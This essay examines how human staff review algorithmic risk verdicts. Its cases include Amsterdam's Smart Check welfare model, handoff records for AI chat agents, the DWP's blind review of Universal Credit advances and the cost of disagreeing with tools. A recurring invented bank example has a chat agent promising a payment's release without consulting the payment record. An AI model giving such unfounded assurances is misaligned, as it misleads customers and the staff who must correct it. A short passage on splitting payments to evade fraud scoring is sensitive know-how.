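Amsterdam piloted a tool called Smart Check in 2023 to pick out welfare applications for investigation. It was an explainable boosting machine with 15 inputs, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an analysis by the investigative journalism group Lighthouse Reports, gives its threshold as 0.56. *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Algorithm Register, says that the tool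 showed which data had led to the label.

Çapkurt describes how staff used this information. The tool scored 1,582 applications and flagged 408. An employee took each flagged application through a flowchart of six questions. One was whether the tool's three most important data points clearly indicated something unlawful. Others were about the applicant's income and assets, their residence status, and whether they lived in supported housing. If the employee thought the application needed investigation, an enforcement specialist investigated it and advised another employee, who made the decision.

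The city introduced the flowchart to prevent confirmation bias, the tendency to notice what supports an existing belief. The design is sensible because it had employees test the system's reasons and also consider questions that did not depend on the score. It is unclear whether the three data points were the ones that mattered most for each applicant or the same three for everyone. Employees could learn from them why they had been given an application only if the data points were chosen for that applicant.

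The city stopped the pilot in November 2023, and accounts of how well the tool worked differ. A project summary on openresearch.amsterdam says it appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives. Lighthouse Reports analysed results that the city had calculated for it and found that the tool mainly increased the number of investigations and was barely more likely than the old method to find applications that deserved investigation. The pilot did not compare employees who saw the reasons with employees who didn't, so it cannot show whether the reasons helped.

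The city's experience with the model shows a limit of giving reasons for single cases. In early tests, the model wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. The city adjusted the training data to correct this. In the pilot, the model instead wrongly flagged Dutch nationals more often than other applicants, and women 22 per cent more often than men. Neither gender nor nationality was among the 15 inputs. An employee could have read every reason for all their own applications without finding this pattern, because it appeared only when analysts compared the error rates of whole groups.

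The clearest benefit of openness in Amsterdam came earlier, from a council of residents and interest groups that advised the city on welfare, rather than from the employees who reviewed applications. In late 2021, the city explained the tool's data and parameters to the council. The council objected to the use of year of birth, among other things, and the developers removed age from the model. The council still wanted the city to abandon the project, partly because only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The Dutch childcare reviewers could not object to the use of nationality as an indicator because they could not see that it was one.

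### Objections to giving reasons

Banks worry that giving reasons will help criminals. In the blocked transfer, a fraudster who knew the contributions could get the victim to send £1 first, so that the payee was no longer new, and then send the rest in amounts too small to stand out.

The usual reply is to give staff and customers different versions. Staff see the whole list, while customers hear facts about their own payment, such as the name mismatch, but no weights, thresholds or ways to lower the score. This would keep most of the rule secret and fit the British requirement to tell customers why a payment is late, but a corrupt or careless employee could still reveal the rule. It also withholds some counterfactuals, which are the most useful explanations for honest customers and fraudsters alike.

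How much secrecy an organisation needs depends on which of the model's inputs people can change. Amsterdam gave journalists several versions of Smart Check, and they used them to see how the model would score an imaginary applicant. A fraudster with the same access could do the same. But inventing a different benefits history is harder than splitting a payment in two, so a welfare office can probably safely reveal more than a bank.

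Staff also differ in how much detail they need. The experts whom Lee and colleagues interviewed wanted short signals that they could compare with their own judgment, and found that long explanations got in the way. Trainees needed fuller reasoning to learn from. One radiologist complained that the systems showed everyone the same thing, and designed one version for experts and another for trainees. A bank could similarly show the two largest contributions first and the rest on request. Trainees would still need time to open the longer version, and someone would have to decide who counts as an expert.

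The most serious objection is that a reason for a score explains the score but is not evidence about the case. The +0.35 for a new payee means that the model scores payments to new payees as riskier. It doesn't show that this payee is a fraudster, since anyone paying a plumber for the first time also has a new payee. A worker who reads the list as four findings against the customer is counting the model's score a second time.

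In October 2024, the Dutch data protection authority advised that when public bodies use risk scores, human review is meaningful only if the official knows how the automated process works and how it influences the decision. Çapkurt thinks this misreads the law. In her view, the European rule is mainly meant to prevent decisions based on the score alone, and it does not require the official to know anything in particular about the model. Understanding the score would not prevent such a decision if the official had nothing else to base it on.

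Even so, supporters of giving reasons can argue that a reason tells the worker where to look for evidence. "Name mismatch" is a weak ground for refusing a payment, but it can prompt the worker to compare the two names. This only works for the model's inputs, and in the blocked transfer, the invented model has no input for the unanswered scam questions. They add nothing to the 0.81, so even an accurate explanation of it would leave them out. A worker who checked all four contributions and found an innocent explanation for each might release the money without knowing that the questions were still unanswered.

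## Giving staff a record of checks and actions

The worker who receives the blocked transfer has to decide what to do about the payment. Much of that decision depends on what the bank has already established, what it still has to find out and what it has told the customer, rather than on how the fraud model arrived at its score of 0.81. This is why some people would give staff a record instead of an explanation of the score. A *handoff record* is structured information passed on with the case. It sets out the checks, results, actions and promises so far, and the reason for the escalation.

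The strongest argument for such a record is that software can produce most of it without interpreting the model. When a payment system checks a payee's name, one program sends the name to another, which returns "match" or "no match". The system can save the input, the answer and the time. Nobody has to choose a reference payment or divide credit between overlapping inputs, and the entry would be the same whether the bank used six readable rules or a model that nobody understands. A worker who doubts that the names differ can also compare them or run the check again, whereas no fact about the payment would confirm a contribution of +0.28.

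A record can also include checks that the model never used, such as the unanswered scam questions.

### The fields of a record

A good record begins with the request in the customer's own words, because the system may have labelled it wrongly. For each check, it gives the input, the result and the time. If a payee name check fails, for example, the worker needs to see both names to judge whether the mismatch is innocent. The worker needs the time because results go out of date. An identity check at 10:02 establishes who ordered a payment, but not who is typing in the chat an hour later.

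The record needs a separate field for checks that the system did not run or finish. The log alone cannot supply this information, because a check that never ran leaves no entry. The designers have to list the checks that this type of payment requires and have the software compare the log with that list.

The record should list each action the system took and whether staff can undo it. This matters more as AI systems do more. TechTarget gives the example of Furnished Finder, a rental-listings company whose AI assistant can answer basic questions. The company is looking at letting it read customers' accounts and later change them, such as by updating a listing's calendar. Staff who take over from an assistant that only answers questions may have to correct an answer, but if it can also change accounts, they may have to reverse a change too.

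Promises are harder to record because they are sentences in a chat, and payment software does not register them as commitments. A language model could search the chat for promises, but it might miss or misread some. A bank could instead let the chat agent give a time only if it gets that time from the payment system, which would log it.

Finally, the record needs the reason for the escalation and the decision the worker has to make. The *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* has a message that would suit the decision field, although it is meant for an agent to ask a person a quick question during a task. The message contains the question, a fixed set of answers, a deadline and a default answer that applies if nobody replies. A bank would have to choose the default carefully, because a default of "release" would send money out whenever staff were too busy to reply.

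### The blocked transfer with and without a record

Suppose the customer ordered the transfer on a Tuesday and later opened a chat to ask where the money was. The agent replied that the bank was reviewing the payment and would release it within two hours. The customer said a plumber was waiting, and the agent passed the chat to a person.

| Field | Handoff record | What the transcript shows |
|---|---|---|
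| Request | Send £1,800 to "Dave's Plumbing", a new payee. Ordered Tuesday 10:02 | A customer wants to know where £1,800 for a plumber is |
| Checks run | Identity: passed, passcode correct, 10:02. Device: passed, customer's usual phone, 10:02. Payee name: failed, entered "Dave's Plumbing", account holder "David Hughes", 10:02 | Nothing |
| Checks not run or not finished | Scam questions: sent 10:03, no answers. Call to customer: not made | Nothing |
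| Actions | Transfer blocked, 10:03. Staff can lift the block, but the bank may be unable to recover the money after release | The bank is reviewing the payment |
| Promises | Release within two hours. Made 11:24, runs out 13:24. The agent did not look up the payment first | Release within two hours |
| Reason for escalation | Fraud score of 0.81, above the threshold of 0.70 | Nothing |
| Decision needed | Release, keep holding or refuse. Grounds for holding, and notice to the customer, due by the end of Wednesday. Hold ends Monday at the latest | Nothing |

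A worker with only the transcript would probably start by asking the customer to prove their identity again. The record shows the worker that the customer already did so at 10:02, although the worker might reasonably repeat the check if the chat came from a different device.

A more dangerous mistake would be to release the money because the customer sounds genuine and the agent has promised it. The scam questions don't appear in the chat, but they have their own line in the record. The worker can also see there that the agent made its promise without looking up the payment, and that they have until 13:24 to correct the promise.

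The record does less to stop a worker from accepting the verdict. It shows the similarity between "Dave" and "David", which might count against the block, but a busy worker could just as easily read "failed" next to 0.81 and leave the block in place. The worker still can't explain the score to the customer.

### Evidence from hospital shift changes

The best evidence on whether structured records prevent mistakes comes from hospitals, where one doctor hands patients over to another at the end of a shift. Without a fixed format, doctors leave out a lot. *Evaluating the Quality of Patient Handoff Communication in the Department of Medicine* describes an audit at a Sudanese hospital. Doctors stated how ill the patient was in 21.6 per cent of the first 37 handoffs observed, and gave a summary statement in 10.8 per cent.

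In *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program*, Starmer and colleagues (2014) tested a remedy called I-PASS on children's wards at nine hospitals in the United States and Canada. They measured errors at each hospital for six months, spent six months introducing the programme, and then measured errors again for six months at the same time of year. The data cover 10,740 admissions.

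I-PASS stands for illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness and contingency plans, and synthesis by receiver, in which the doctor taking over repeats the main points back. The trainee doctors on these wards used the format both in conversation and in a written document for every patient. They also attended a two-hour workshop, practised in role play and worked through a computer module. Senior doctors observed their handoffs and gave feedback, and the hospitals ran a publicity campaign with posters and a logo.

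To find errors, a research nurse at each hospital went through the patient records and orders five days a week and collected reports from staff. Two doctors then classified each incident without knowing whether it came from before or after the programme.

| Per 100 admissions | Before | After | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All medical errors | 24.5 | 18.8 | Yes |
| Harm caused by an error | 4.7 | 3.3 | Yes |
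| Errors in diagnosis | 3.3 | 2.1 | Yes |
| Errors with medication | 12.0 | 11.1 | No |
| Harm from treatment without any error | 3.0 | 2.8 | No |

Errors fell by 23 per cent and the harm they caused fell by 30 per cent. Harm from treatment without any error hardly changed, which supports the result because better handoffs should not affect that kind of harm. If it had fallen just as much, the more likely explanation would be that the later patients were less ill or that the nurses had searched less thoroughly.

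The study had no comparison group of hospitals without the programme, and Starmer and colleagues accept that their design cannot prove what caused the improvement. They also introduced all the parts of I-PASS together, so nobody can tell from the results how much the written record contributed and how much came from the training, the observation or the repeating back. A bank that copied only the form would be adopting one part of the programme.

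Handoffs improved at all nine hospitals, but errors fell significantly at only six. At one hospital the error rate rose from 22.1 to 26.0 per 100 admissions, although this could be due to chance. Two hospitals that started with more than 50 errors per 100 admissions account for much of the overall fall. The combined rate at the other seven fell by about 13 per cent.

Medication errors made up almost half of all errors before the programme and barely fell afterwards, even though the written documents included a medication list more often. Many of these errors may have had nothing to do with handoffs, but designers still should not assume that adding a field to a record will prevent mistakes about the information in it.

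*Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention*, a later study, reports that 60 per cent of the 54 staff who answered a survey believed the programme had reduced errors and near misses. But rates of readmission, infection, blood clots and delirium did not differ significantly between about 1,000 patients admitted before the programme and a similar number admitted afterwards. These complications have many causes, so the result does not contradict the earlier study, which counted errors directly. But it suggests that a bank should not rely on staff approval to judge whether its record works.

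### What carries over to software

Fixed fields carry over well. *Addition of CORES to the I-PASS Handoff* says the clearest limitation of I-PASS is the difficulty of keeping staff to the format. It cites a 2016 study by Clarke and colleagues in which a structured electronic tool raised trainees' compliance from 73 to 96 per cent and halved communication errors. Software that fills in the fields itself should do better still, because it won't leave one out through tiredness or forgetfulness.

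Other parts of a hospital handoff are harder to reproduce. A doctor who has treated a patient can point out the one fact that worries them and answer questions. A log doesn't show which entry matters most. A chat agent could answer the worker's questions, but it would be generating new text, which could be wrong.

The doctors in these studies also shared a profession, whereas the bank's worker may not know what the payee-name check compares and so may not understand an entry that is clear to the engineer who built the check. Hospitals also tested I-PASS mostly for handing over several patients at once, at a time both doctors expected. The worker in the blocked transfer takes over one case mid-conversation, while a customer waits for a reply.

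Contingency plans deserve more attention from software designers. For the blocked transfer, a plan could be "If nobody has reached the customer by 13:00, try again before the promise runs out" or "If the answers suggest that someone is coaching the customer, keep the hold". A bank could write many of these in advance.

### What current designs hand over

CHAP, a draft that the company Brightbeam AI published in June 2026, has the most detailed rules for keeping a record. Every message that its coordinating software accepts, such as a new task or a human decision, becomes an entry in a log that participants can add to but not edit. The software should save the entry and the change to the case together or not at all, so that the case can't change without an entry. If someone reverses a decision, the reversal becomes a new entry and the original entry stays.

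The protocol can also record what an agent looked up by having its output cite each relevant lookup. The output may include a *hash* of the data that went in and came out. A hash is a short code calculated from data, and it changes if anyone alters the data. An auditor could use these citations to check whether the chat agent consulted the payment record before making its promise. The receiving worker would also need access to the original data, because a hash can confirm that a result is unchanged but does not reveal what the result was.

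For shift changes, CHAP has a handoff message with task summaries, current status, next action, blockers and policy limits. The software reassigns the tasks once the recipient accepts. The CHAP draft gives the example of a customer-support team at three in the morning. The incoming shift leader used to spend twenty minutes piecing the night together from a 200-message thread and two other systems, but now receives a list of three cases and a note. One case is waiting for the customer, another is with the legal team, and the third has an AI agent's draft that nobody should approve because the agent quoted an out-of-date shipping policy.

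Almost everything useful in that message is in the free-text note a person wrote. The protocol keeps the note and attaches it to the right cases, but an AI agent could fill in the same message and leave out a promise without breaking the format. It is also unclear whether any of this helps staff. The draft calls for pilots and comparative studies, and warns that structured review could overburden reviewers or encourage them to approve mechanically.

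Twilio (2026), a communications software company, describes a handoff that starts when the agent's language model decides a person should take over. The model calls a handoff tool and writes a short reason. The software passes on identifiers for the conversation, the customer's profile and the stored customer data, along with any attributes the client company has defined. Administrators can turn on a trial feature that shows the worker an AI-written summary.

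A bank could use the custom attributes to record its check results and promises, but it would have to build that itself. The reason could also mislead staff. The chat agent's model might write "customer wants to know when the payment will arrive", which describes the chat accurately but omits the fraud score, because that came from a different system.

| Design | What the worker receives | What a bank would still need to add or confirm |
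|---|---|---|
| CHAP | Summaries, status, next action, blockers and policy limits, with a log behind them | A field for promises, and access to the lookup results |
| TechTarget | Transcript, account history, actions, reason, next steps, risk flags | Unfinished checks, and promises outside the transcript |
| Microsoft Copilot Studio | Conversation history and relevant variables | Check results, unless the variables include them |
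| Intercom Fin | Conversation, with an optional AI-written summary | Checks and actions outside the conversation |
| Salesforce Agentforce | Complete email thread | Checks and actions outside the thread |
| Twilio | Identifiers, custom attributes, a written reason, an optional AI-written summary | Check results, the block and the promise, as custom attributes |

The entries for Microsoft, Intercom and Salesforce are based on the description of their documentation in *Understanding-First AI Engineering*. They cover the documented functions, and a company could add more when it sets up the product.

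### Checking that the worker has understood

*Understanding-First AI Engineering* examined those three products as possible examples of what it calls "tested handover", but found no test of the worker's understanding in their documentation. Twilio likewise describes a worker who reads the summary before greeting the customer, and says this ensures that "no context is lost", but a worker can have a summary on the screen and still miss a promise recorded in it.

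In a tested handover, the people taking over have to explain what they are responsible for, apply the relevant knowledge and identify what remains unresolved. Any gaps go into the shared record for someone to follow up. This is similar to repeating information back in I-PASS, but the person taking over has to do more. In the blocked transfer, before letting the worker release the money, the bank's software could require them to enter which checks are unfinished and when the promise expires.

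Such a test would catch a worker who had not opened the record, but not one who had copied both answers from the screen without thinking about them. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* cautions that a successful readback does not establish full understanding, and that tests should be proportionate to the responsibility. The paper proposes the method but does not try it on staff. A bank might reasonably reserve the test for decisions that are hard to reverse, such as releasing a large payment, and let workers take over routine questions without it.

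### Time, clutter and missing reasons

Staff may have little time to read a record. The designers of the fraud simulator *PixSim* assumed that an analyst has about six minutes for a case. But the record for the blocked transfer has only about 130 words, and reading it probably takes less time than repeating the identity check. In the I-PASS study, spoken handoffs took 2.4 minutes per patient before the programme and 2.5 minutes after it, although doctors covered more of the required points. Those doctors had training, so a bank should expect its staff to be slower at first. Putting the decision and the nearest deadline at the top of the record would help.

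Choosing what to leave out is harder. The full action log of even a short chat could contain dozens of entries, most of them useless to the worker. But selecting entries involves some of the interpretation that a record was meant to avoid. Fixed rules are predictable but may drop the one entry that matters in an unusual case, while a language model could adapt its selection to the case but might misjudge what matters. A sensible compromise is to show the same fields every time and link each one to the full log entries.

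A short, tidy list can also look more complete and reliable than it is. The Dutch benefits agency sometimes failed to register documents properly, and staff then wrongly adjusted benefits. In a handoff record, "parent did not send document" would have presented the agency's mistake as the parent's. "No document on file" would have been accurate and prompted a careful reviewer to ask whether the parent had sent it.

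A log that nobody can edit also conflicts with the right people have under European law to have their personal data erased. CHAP lists this conflict as unfinished work. In the meantime, it recommends storing sensitive material elsewhere and keeping only a reference and a hash in the log.

The most serious objection is that a record shows what the system did but not why. Supporters answer this well for the blocked transfer. The bank needs facts about the payment to justify holding it, such as the name mismatch, and +0.28 is only a fact about the model. The record can also help explain the chat agent's behaviour. If the agent looked nothing up before promising release within two hours, the worker knows that the promise had no basis in the payment record.

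This answer depends on the bank having run several separate checks. If a medical model reads a chest scan and defers with a score of 0.55, the record would contain little more than the scan, the score and the deferral thresholds. It would not show the radiologist which part of the image made the case difficult. A record would also be of little help to the banker who asked Lee and colleagues which factors to change after a loan refusal, because a list of completed checks does not show what would have changed the result. Records are therefore most useful where a system works in steps that a person can verify, as customer-service agents and payment systems often do. Where a single model produces the whole verdict, staff who want to understand it still need the system's reasons.

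## Keeping the system's verdict from staff

Some people would withhold the system's verdict from the receiving worker, at least until the worker has reached a decision. They argue that a second decision checks the first only if the person making it works independently. *Blind review* means review by a person who does not see the system's verdict.

To see what independence is worth, take 100 honest benefit applications that a model has wrongly flagged as fraud. A reviewer who judges them alone, and wrongly refuses one honest application in ten, will refuse 10 and pay the other 90. If the same reviewer sees the verdict and simply goes along with it half the time, 50 applicants lose their money that way. The reviewer also wrongly refuses 5 of the other 50, which makes 55. In general, let c be the share of cases in which the reviewer copies the verdict, and e the reviewer's own error rate in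 the rest. The share of the model's mistakes that survive the review is then:

c + (1 − c) × e

Better training in reading applications lowers only e. If c is one half, even a reviewer whose own judgment is perfect lets half of the model's mistakes through.

Even diligent staff can show *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output when it is wrong. The recruiting director interviewed by Lee and colleagues felt a need to defend going against a recommendation, and staff face that pressure only once they have seen one. Hiding the verdict also makes agreement more informative. A worker who decides to hold the transfer without seeing the system's 0.81 gives the bank a second opinion, but if they had seen it first, the bank could not tell whether they had checked the payment or copied the score.

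Even when reviewers can't see the model's score, they may rely on the same file as the model. If an office has lost a document from that file, the gap can lead both to a wrong decision.

### A British model for benefit advances

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses blind review for some payments of Universal Credit, a benefit for people who are out of work or on low incomes. New claimants can ask for an advance, a loan to cover their bills until the first regular payment. In 2024–25, DWP paid 1.4 million advances worth £0.8 billion.

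Currie and Spring (2025), in *Algorithmic Accountability in the UK*, pieced together how DWP checks these requests from 51 freedom of information requests and the documents they produced. A machine-learning model, which DWP trained on past advance claims, went live in May 2022. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, an entry in the government's collection of algorithm records, fills in more of the process:

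1. The model reads the claim data and estimates the probability that the request is fraudulent.
2. If the model rates the request as high risk, DWP refers it to an employee before paying.
3. DWP also refers a control group, which includes randomly chosen requests that the model rated as low risk.
4. The employee reviews the available information and approves or declines the advance.

DWP does not give the employee a risk rating or tell them that a model made the referral. According to Currie and Spring, caseworkers also do not know when a case was chosen at random.

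The campaign group Foxglove gives a similar account. In 2021, it and the Greater Manchester Coalition of Disabled People began investigating a DWP algorithm they suspected of unfairly targeting disabled people. Foxglove's *We forced the DWP to explain its benefits fraud algorithm* reports that caseworkers do not see the score and receive a random mix of high-scoring and low-scoring cases. Foxglove does not name the algorithm, but its description fits the advances model. Although these accounts agree, they rely largely on what DWP disclosed rather than on observation of caseworkers at work.

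### What the control group makes measurable

Control cases give staff a reason not to assume that every case is suspicious. They also let an organisation measure how well its model performs. In an invented batch of 1,000 requests, the model flagged 800 and the office picked the other 200 at random from all requests, whatever their scores, and staff do not know which are which.

| Group | Cases | Declined | Share declined |
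|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 800 | 96 | 12% |
| Control | 200 | 8 | 4% |

The ratio of 12 to 4 is three. Staff would have expected to decline about 32 of 800 randomly chosen requests, so using the model helped them find about 64 more to decline.

The control group also helps estimate how many requests the model passes that staff would decline. If the office received 10,000 requests in the period, staff would have declined about 400 if they had read them all. They declined 96 of the flagged requests, so the model passed roughly 300 that they would have declined. A model can therefore find requests that staff would decline at three times the rate of random selection and still miss three-quarters of them. These estimates are rough because they rest on only eight refusals in the control group. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 1.5 to 6.

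Showing reviewers the scores would spoil the comparison. If the model's flags were no better than random, blind reviewers would decline 4 per cent of both groups, or 32 of the 800 flagged requests. But if reviewers saw the high scores and refused another 64 people because of them, they would decline 96. The table would then look the same as before, and the office would wrongly credit the model with a ratio of three. Low scores could also distort the figures, since a reviewer who trusts them may read the control cases less carefully and miss real fraud. The distortion could then spread to later versions of the model, because DWP, like the Dutch benefits agency, trains its model on the outcomes of past cases.

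Staff can still guess when the score is hidden. In the invented batch, four cases in five are flagged, and a worker who knew that could reasonably treat them all as suspect. This suspicion would harm applicants and make the model look worse. If staff wrongly refused another 5 per cent of each group, the rates would be 17 and 9 per cent, and the ratio would fall to 1.9. A larger control group would give staff less reason for suspicion, but it would take more of their time and put more people through a review that nothing in their application had prompted.

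### "Around 3 times"

DWP says its model is "around 3 times" more effective than a control group at identifying fraud risk. The statistical annex to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a fairness assessment with the same title as the algorithm record, gives the figure as 2.9. That figure compares the share of high-risk requests that staff confirmed as fraudulent with the share in a random sample.

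The annex describes that sample as a mixture of low-risk and high-risk requests "in equal proportions". This cannot mean that half the requests were low-risk and half high-risk. If h is the fraud rate among high-risk requests and l the rate among low-risk ones, such a mixture would have a fraud rate of (h + l)/2, so h would be at most twice the mixture's rate, even if no low-risk request were fraudulent. Presumably DWP either weighted the results or took the same fraction of each group, say one request in fifty. Both methods would make the sample resemble requests in general, as the invented control group does.

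The assessment gives the ratio but not the two rates behind it, which matter a great deal to applicants. A ratio of three could come from rates of 30 and 10 per cent, with staff approving 70 of every 100 people the model flagged, or from rates of 3 and 1 per cent, with staff approving 97.

DWP also counts a flag as correct whenever staff decline to pay. Blind review keeps the score from influencing that decision, but the decision can still be wrong. For example, if the model flags people because they have recently moved house, and staff decline to pay them for the same bad reason, the ratio will rise.

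*DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing* (Schofield, 2025), a letter to MPs from DWP's top civil servant at the time, reports that over three years staff rejected about 7,000 requests that the model had identified, which directly saved less than £5.0 million. Schofield also wrote that DWP has no formal programme of random checks to measure what proportion of advance requests are fraudulent. A large enough control group could supply a rough estimate.

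DWP puts the median delay for honest applicants at one day. The median request that the model rated as high risk and staff then approved was paid the next day, the same as for DWP's other fraud controls. The median request that no fraud control had picked out was paid the same day. A day is a short wait for most people, but applicants ask for an advance because they need money quickly. The median would also still be one day if a tenth of these applicants had waited a fortnight, so it doesn't show how long the slowest cases took.

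### Who gets selected

A reviewer can only approve or decline a request that has already reached them and cannot undo the selection, although DWP calls the human decision the "ultimate safeguard". DWP's fairness assessment shows how uneven the selection was between April 2024 and March 2025. In this table, 1.00 means a group was as likely to be selected as its comparison group.

| Group | Comparison group | Likelihood of a flag | Likelihood of refusal once flagged |
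|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Reported an illness | Reported no illness | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The model flagged people aged 55 to 65 almost three times as often as those aged 35 to 44, but among the people it flagged, staff refused the older group far less often. This is good evidence that the model was selecting too many older people, and it is stronger because staff couldn't see the model's scores. If they had seen them, they might have refused more of the older applicants and made the flags look justified. Hiding the verdict therefore helped to expose the problem, but the older applicants still had to go through the review.

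The system was less fair to non-UK nationals than the refusal rates suggest. Staff refused flagged applicants at nearly the same rate whatever their nationality, but the model flagged non-UK nationals 2.27 times as often as UK nationals. Non-UK nationals were therefore also more than twice as likely to go through a review that ended in approval.

*DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) describes an inquiry by the IMA, which monitors the rights of EU citizens in Britain. After visiting the site and viewing classified information, the IMA accepted that nationality is not a risk factor in the model. This is consistent with the disparity, because other inputs can vary with nationality. Error rates in Amsterdam's welfare model also differed by nationality, although the model did not use it. DWP said it would retrain the advances model to reduce the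 differences by age and nationality, so those differences may have changed since.

Foxglove concluded that, to the best of its knowledge, the algorithm was not causing DWP to target disabled people unfairly. The low figure for people who reported an illness gives this some support, though DWP warns that a reported illness may not meet the legal definition of a disability. An earlier analysis, from February 2024, found statistically significant disparities for disability, age, marital status and nationality. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports that redactions in the released copy hid whether disabled people fared better or worse. The algorithm influences who faces a review, though Foxglove may well be right that it does not influence the outcome of a caseworker's review.

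### What a blind reviewer cannot do

An applicant whose advance is late may ask why DWP picked them. The employee can't answer because they don't know whether the request came from the model, the control group or another fraud control. Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project, a legal charity, told Trendall (*What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, 2026) that people need to know when an automated tool plays a part in a decision about them so they can exercise their rights.

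A colleague who was not reviewing the case could give the explanation instead, but DWP would have to be willing to disclose it. Trendall notes that the department withheld 17 fields of its algorithm record, saying they could help fraudsters. In October 2026, an MP asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation each year and what proportion of referrals proved right. The reply, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), was that DWP does not use such models to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation". It gave no figures on the reviews that the advances model triggers.

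Blind reviewers also cannot check a suspicion they don't know about. If a model flagged a request because four other applicants had given the same bank account, a reviewer who sees only one file might find nothing wrong and approve the payment. The office would then count a correct flag as a mistake, so blind review can make a model look less accurate than it is.

An office could avoid some of this by giving staff the facts without the verdict. Its software could run the same checks on every referred case, including the control cases, and report findings such as "this account appears in four other requests" without a score. The worker could verify the finding and ask about it. This approach would not help when a high score comes from a combination of inputs that no single check covers.

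Blind review would be harder to arrange for the blocked transfer. The bank could remove the 0.81 from the handoff record, but the worker could still infer from the block that a system suspected fraud. The bank could not get round this by also holding ordinary payments as a control group, because British rules do not let it delay a payment for days without reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. Appeals are also hard to review blind, since the customer's complaint reveals the verdict. The method works best where the system refers a case before acting on it, as it does at DWP. Even there, it can't make up for harsh rules or poor files, as in the Dutch childcare case, where reviewers did not see risk scores either.

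### Deciding first, then seeing the verdict

A compromise is to hide the verdict only until the worker has made a decision:

1. The worker receives the facts of the case without the score or the reasons for it.
2. The worker records a decision, the main ground for it and how sure they are. The software locks this entry.
3. The software reveals the verdict and any reasons for it.
4. The worker keeps or changes the decision. If they change it, they note which fact persuaded them.

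The worker who missed the shared bank account would get a second chance to find it and could explain the referral to the applicant afterwards. The organisation could still use the locked decisions to evaluate its model, because the score had not influenced them.

The organisation could also measure how seeing the system's verdict changes its staff's decisions. For example, a worker's first decision might differ from the verdict in 100 cases, and the worker might switch in 40 of them. If later evidence shows that 25 switches corrected a mistake and 15 replaced a right decision with a wrong one, seeing the verdict led to a net gain of 10 correct decisions. If instead 15 switches corrected a mistake and 25 introduced one, the organisation would do better to keep the verdict hidden.

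DWP's employees stop after the second step, so its figures cannot show whether revealing the score later would help. A fair test would randomly assign cases to staff who never see the verdict, staff who see it from the start, and staff who see it after deciding. It would need to compare their decisions with what later proved true, which is difficult for refusals because a bank that stops a payment, for example, may never learn whether it was fraudulent.

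The test should also look for new problems. Workers who know that the verdict is coming may make a careless first decision, and others may defend theirs out of pride when the system is right. Having to name a fact before switching should discourage conformity, but it could also deter a worker from switching when they rightly sense that they have missed something. Making two decisions also takes longer, which matters to an analyst who has six minutes for a case.

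DWP may soon have a suitable place for such a test. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* reports that the department is trying out another model, which helps choose existing claims for review. Staff will still decide every case. The article cites Administrative Fairness Lab research which found that only 21 per cent of these reviews identify a payment error. Reviewers therefore need to be able to recognise a correct claim even when a model has selected it.

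## Giving staff authority and time

Reasons, records and blind review all change what the receiving worker knows. People who hold the fourth view think organisations often turn to these measures too soon, and should first make sure that staff can reverse a verdict, have time to examine it and face no extra burden when they disagree. A worker who isn't allowed to release the £1,800 will leave the block in place whatever they learn about it, and one with forty more alerts waiting may never open the record. If keeping the block takes one click but lifting it takes a written explanation, a worker with doubts may keep it to avoid the extra work.

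### What disagreement costs

A simple model shows how good information can fail to change a decision. Suppose the worker can either keep the block or lift it, and thinks that either mistake would be equally bad. Let q be the worker's own estimate of the probability that the block is wrong. Let v be the value they place on getting the decision right, in minutes of work they would give up for it, and let k be the extra minutes that lifting the block takes compared with keeping it. Keeping the block is then worth (1 − q)v to the worker, and lifting it is worth qv − k. The worker lifts the block only if:

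q > 1/2 + k/(2v)

With no extra work, k is zero, and the worker lifts the block as soon as they think it is more likely wrong than right. If v is 20 minutes, and the form and a supervisor's signature take 8 minutes, they need to be more than 70 per cent sure it is wrong. Suppose they read the handoff record, notice that "Dave's Plumbing" could well be David Hughes, and raise their estimate that the block is wrong from 40 to 65 per cent. That would be enough for them to lift it if there were no form, but with the form they keep a block that they believe is probably a mistake. If k is larger than v, the worker keeps the block even when certain it is wrong, just as a worker with no power to lift it would have to.

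A bank could also remove the bias by asking staff for a short reason whether they agree or disagree with the system, since the bias comes only from one choice taking more effort than the other. This takes more staff time, but it gives the bank a reason for every decision.

Some imbalance is justified, because the two mistakes are rarely equally bad. A bank may never recover money it has released to a scammer, but it can still send a payment it has wrongly held. It could reasonably ask for a second signature on large releases, provided someone is available to sign. Fraudsters also target staff who can release money on their own, and may be as good at persuading them as they were at persuading the customer.

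### The Home Office's immigration tool

The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, uses a tool with this kind of imbalance. Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) recommends which immigration case staff should look at next and what action they might consider. It applies "business rules", conditions that include or exclude records. The Home Office told the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, that the tool gives staff more time for casework because they don't have to search for the next case.

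Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment* describes documents that the campaign group obtained after a year of freedom of information requests. Officials must explain why they reject a recommendation, but not why they accept one. They also have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance. Privacy International argues that this design pushes staff to accept recommendations, especially when they have targets to meet and a backlog of cases.

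The explanation rule is a clear example of k in the model above. The time limits are harder to interpret. A longer period for changing a rejection might encourage staff to reconsider rejections in particular, but it might also exist because staff start work on an accepted recommendation immediately.

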